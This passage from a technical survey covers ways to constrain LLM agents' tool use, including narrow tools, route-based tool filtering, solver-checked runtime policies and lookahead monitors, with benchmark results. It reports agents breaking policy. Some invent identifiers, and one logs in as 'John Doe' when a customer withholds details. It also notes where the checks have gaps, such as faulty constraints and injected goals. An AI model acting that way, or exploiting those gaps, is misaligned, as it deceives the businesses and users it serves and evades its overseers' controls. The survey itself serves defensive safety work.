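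Tools from the short lists for separate tasks can also combine. An agent could write `clean.sh` during one task and run it during the next, even if no task offers tools for both writing and running files. To rule this out, the developer must reset the directory between tasks or analyse the tasks together.

### Narrower tools and fixed workflows

A general-purpose shell can undo the restriction. An agent without `share_file` can still upload a file by running a command, or download a program that does the work of the missing tools. Eight tools that include a shell may therefore do everything that 100 can. A developer could replace `execute_command` with narrow tools that accept no free text, such as `list_files` and `run_backup`. The agent could still write `clean.sh` but could not run it.

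If the agent needs a shell, the developer can enforce rules in the operating system instead. A rule that protects `ledger.txt` then applies whether the agent types `rm` or runs a script containing that command. *ActPlane* (2026) tests this approach on workplace tasks that an agent can complete only by causing harm, such as leaking passwords. The number of tasks with unsafe outcomes fell from 106 to 28. The system also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

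Restrictions can make an agent much less useful. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in which the user asks for something harmful fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of these attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Developers can therefore restrict an agent with little loss of usefulness when they know in advance which abilities its tasks need.

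A fixed workflow also sets the order of the calls. An agent that must find an invoice, read it, request approval and then pay has one possible sequence instead of the 1,296 that six tools allow in four calls. Checkers such as Agentproof can examine these workflows quickly. However, the agent can't take a useful step that the developer left out, and it can still pay the wrong amount if the model chooses the arguments.

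### Showing only the next tool

Babu and Iyer automate the choice of tools with *causal minimal tool filtering*. Before each step, the program uses the tools' contracts to find the shortest route to the user's goal and shows the model only the first tool on that route.

Suppose a user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 PM. The `update_event` tool needs the event's identifier, which the agent doesn't have yet, so the program shows the model only `search_events`. Once the search has returned the identifier, the program shows only `update_event`. It never shows `create_event` or `delete_event`, although both are calendar tools.

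Babu and Iyer compared this with other ways of choosing tools, using four language models, 102 tasks and 100 tools.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| every tool whose inputs are available | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
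| every tool on the shortest route | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| next tool on the shortest route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

A shorter list doesn't help by itself, since agents given five tools chosen by keyword matching did worse than agents given all 100. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained the most from the filter. It completed 48% of tasks with all the tools and 94% with one tool at a time.

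This tested reliability, not safety. The tools returned prepared results, the contracts were correct and nobody attacked the agents. The filter also finds a route to whatever goal it receives. If planted instructions changed the goal to publishing the payroll, the filter would show the agent the tools for doing that, one at a time. Babu and Iyer's formula can penalise risky tools, but the main experiments penalised every tool equally.

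### Checking each call as it happens

A *runtime check* examines each call just before it runs. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested one on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent had 13 tools, 50 tasks and a policy of 1,242 words. The method has four steps:

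1. Before the agent starts, people translate the policy into logical constraints with help from a language model, then correct them by hand.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the program intercepts it. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the arguments, such as when the customer booked.
3. A solver called Z3 looks for a way to make the constraints, the facts and the statement "this call is permitted" all true at once.
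4. If Z3 finds one, the call runs. If none exists, the program blocks the call and tells the agent which constraints conflict. The agent can try up to three new plans.

The translation caused the most trouble. Suppose the policy permits cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. One draft contained a constraint like

booked within 24 hours → cancellation permitted

For a booking made 30 hours ago, the left side is false, so the whole formula is true whether or not cancellation is permitted. Z3 can therefore set "cancellation permitted" to true, and the forbidden call runs. The constraint has to work in both directions:

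booked within 24 hours ↔ cancellation permitted

where ↔ means "exactly when". Winston and colleagues found some of these gaps by running the benchmark and repairing the constraints, so they tuned and tested the system on the same tasks.

With the checker, 29% of the agent's write calls (calls that change data) were invalid, compared with about half without it, but the agent also made slightly fewer correct write calls. It completed about as many tasks as it did without the checker, and more consistently: the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell by 26% between one attempt and four, compared with 40% without the checker. Some of the remaining invalid calls may have obeyed the policy but been wrong for the task. Others may have passed the checker because a constraint was faulty or the language model extracted a fact incorrectly.

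Sankar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking facts from the company's database rather than the conversation. Their checker also blocks a call if a fact it needs is missing. They proved in Lean that the checker applies its rules correctly, although the proof can't show that the rules match the company's policy. In retail, airline and telecom tasks with five models, at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data ran without the checker, and none ran with it. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker and 70.9% when it explained why it had blocked a call, a difference small enough to be chance.

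Runtime checks can block harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test of general monitoring rules on recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

### What a check on one call costs and misses

With 40 independent tools, a full search in advance visits 1.1 trillion states. An agent that makes 20 calls passes through at most 21 of them, and a runtime check examines only those. The work per call depends on the rules and how much of the past they refer to, not on the number of possible futures. For the rule about email and the salary file, the program has to remember only one digit, so checking the thousandth call takes no longer than the first. Dantas and colleagues list the overhead of AgentSpec's monitor as constant per action.

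Some checks are slower, such as those that use a solver on complicated constraints or a long record of calls, but even these don't have to explore what the agent might do next.

Checking each call on its own can allow one that leads to a dead end. Suppose an agent may open a network port for maintenance but must close it before finishing, and closing it requires an administrator's code that the agent has no way to get. The call to `open_port` breaks no rule, so the check lets it run. After that, the agent can't meet the requirement, whether it continues or stops. Blocking further calls doesn't help, because blocking can't make an agent carry out a required action.

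*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to look ahead. Its program allows a call only if the agent can still finish the task within the rules afterwards. Before the agent starts, the program turns the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It then marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. During a task, it only tracks the agent's position in the game and looks up the marks. In the maintenance example, it would block `open_port`.

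The game records only facts that the rules mention, so it can be much smaller than the agent's full state space. It can still grow exponentially with the number of rules, and it misses any effect that the rules leave out. A language model translates the written manual into rules, and there is no guarantee that the translation is right.

The program also suggests a permitted call that would make progress. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 34% of a set of airline tasks without the program and 61% with it. Without such advice, agents can get stuck. In one task, the user asked for a business-class seat that the rules didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and five runs ended without any flight.

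### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task without breaking a rule. It tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the strictest version, the model running the agent also checked each call against the policy. This check blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

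| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

One violation anywhere in a run is enough to make it unsafe, so blocking most unsafe actions may make very few more runs safe. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one case, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent logged in as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. When an action was rejected, agents usually got stuck instead of finding a permitted way to continue.

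Safe completion was just as low or lower without the checker, so the table doesn't support the claim by Dantas and colleagues that enforcement reduces safe completion. It does show that a checker can block most unsafe actions while the agent still completes few tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low" because it comes from one study and nobody has replicated the exact figures. Sah and colleagues also describe the 94% inconsistently, once as a share of unsafe actions and once as a share of runs.

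Other experiments show that blocking can help agents finish their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four simple checks to τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools accept many changes that the policy forbids. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. A forbidden change makes the task fail by leaving the database in the wrong state, so blocking it gives the agent another chance.

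Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another blocked 42 baggage changes, only two of which were real violations. In one task, the checks repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a check can guarantee that a known forbidden call won't run, but not that the agent will complete the task.

A completed task isn't evidence of safety either. *AgentS4D* (2026) tests 20 combinations of models and agent software on risky office tasks, and 70.65% of the completed runs were unsafe. Developers therefore need to count the tasks agents complete safely as well as the calls a checker blocks.

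### When an earlier verdict expires

An advance analysis covers one version of the tool registry. Adding a tool may make new states reachable, and the old ones stay reachable because the agent can still do everything it could do before. A proof that nothing forbidden can happen may therefore no longer hold, but any violation already found remains possible. If a tool is removed instead, the proof still holds, but a known violation may no longer be possible.

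| Change | Proof that nothing forbidden can happen | Known violation |
|---|---|---|
| add a tool | expires | still possible |
| remove a tool | still holds | may be gone |
| change what a tool does | expires | may be gone |

The table doesn't apply to rules that require an action. If a developer removes `close_port`, an agent that could follow the maintenance rule no longer can.

A changed tool is easy to overlook because a server's developer can update the code without changing the tool's name, description or schema. If `write_file` starts to overwrite existing files, the agent can destroy the ledger's contents with a single call. In a registry of 921 tools, one change per tool per year would mean about 2.5 changes a day, so a 13-day search would be out of date before it finished. Recomputing a closure is fast enough to keep up, but someone still has to notice the change and correct the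 contract. The protocol also changes. Li and colleagues count four versions of MCP in 13 months.

A developer can store a verdict with the exact version of every tool, contract and rule it covers, and repeat the analysis when any of them changes. For a tool on someone else's server, the developer may only be able to check whether the definition has changed, and the code can change while the definition stays the same.

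Rules for runtime checks also need testing. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a test that detects rules that block the tools an agent needs to satisfy them. One such rule would have made every retail conversation in τ²-bench impossible to complete. The test takes milliseconds, so a program can repeat it whenever it loads the rules.

Even the check of a single call can be out of date by the time the call runs, for instance if an order ships just after the program approves its cancellation. To prevent this, Sankar and colleagues tie a customer's confirmation to one exact call and one version of the relevant data, and the agent can use the confirmation only once. But blocking a call after every change would also stop work that the change doesn't affect. For example, an approved refund may still be correct after the customer updates a phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* therefore tests whether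 a change makes the action invalid.

A tool result that fails *Soteria*'s check against the contract is sometimes the first sign that a verdict no longer holds. After a network timeout, by contrast, the system lets the agent try the call again.
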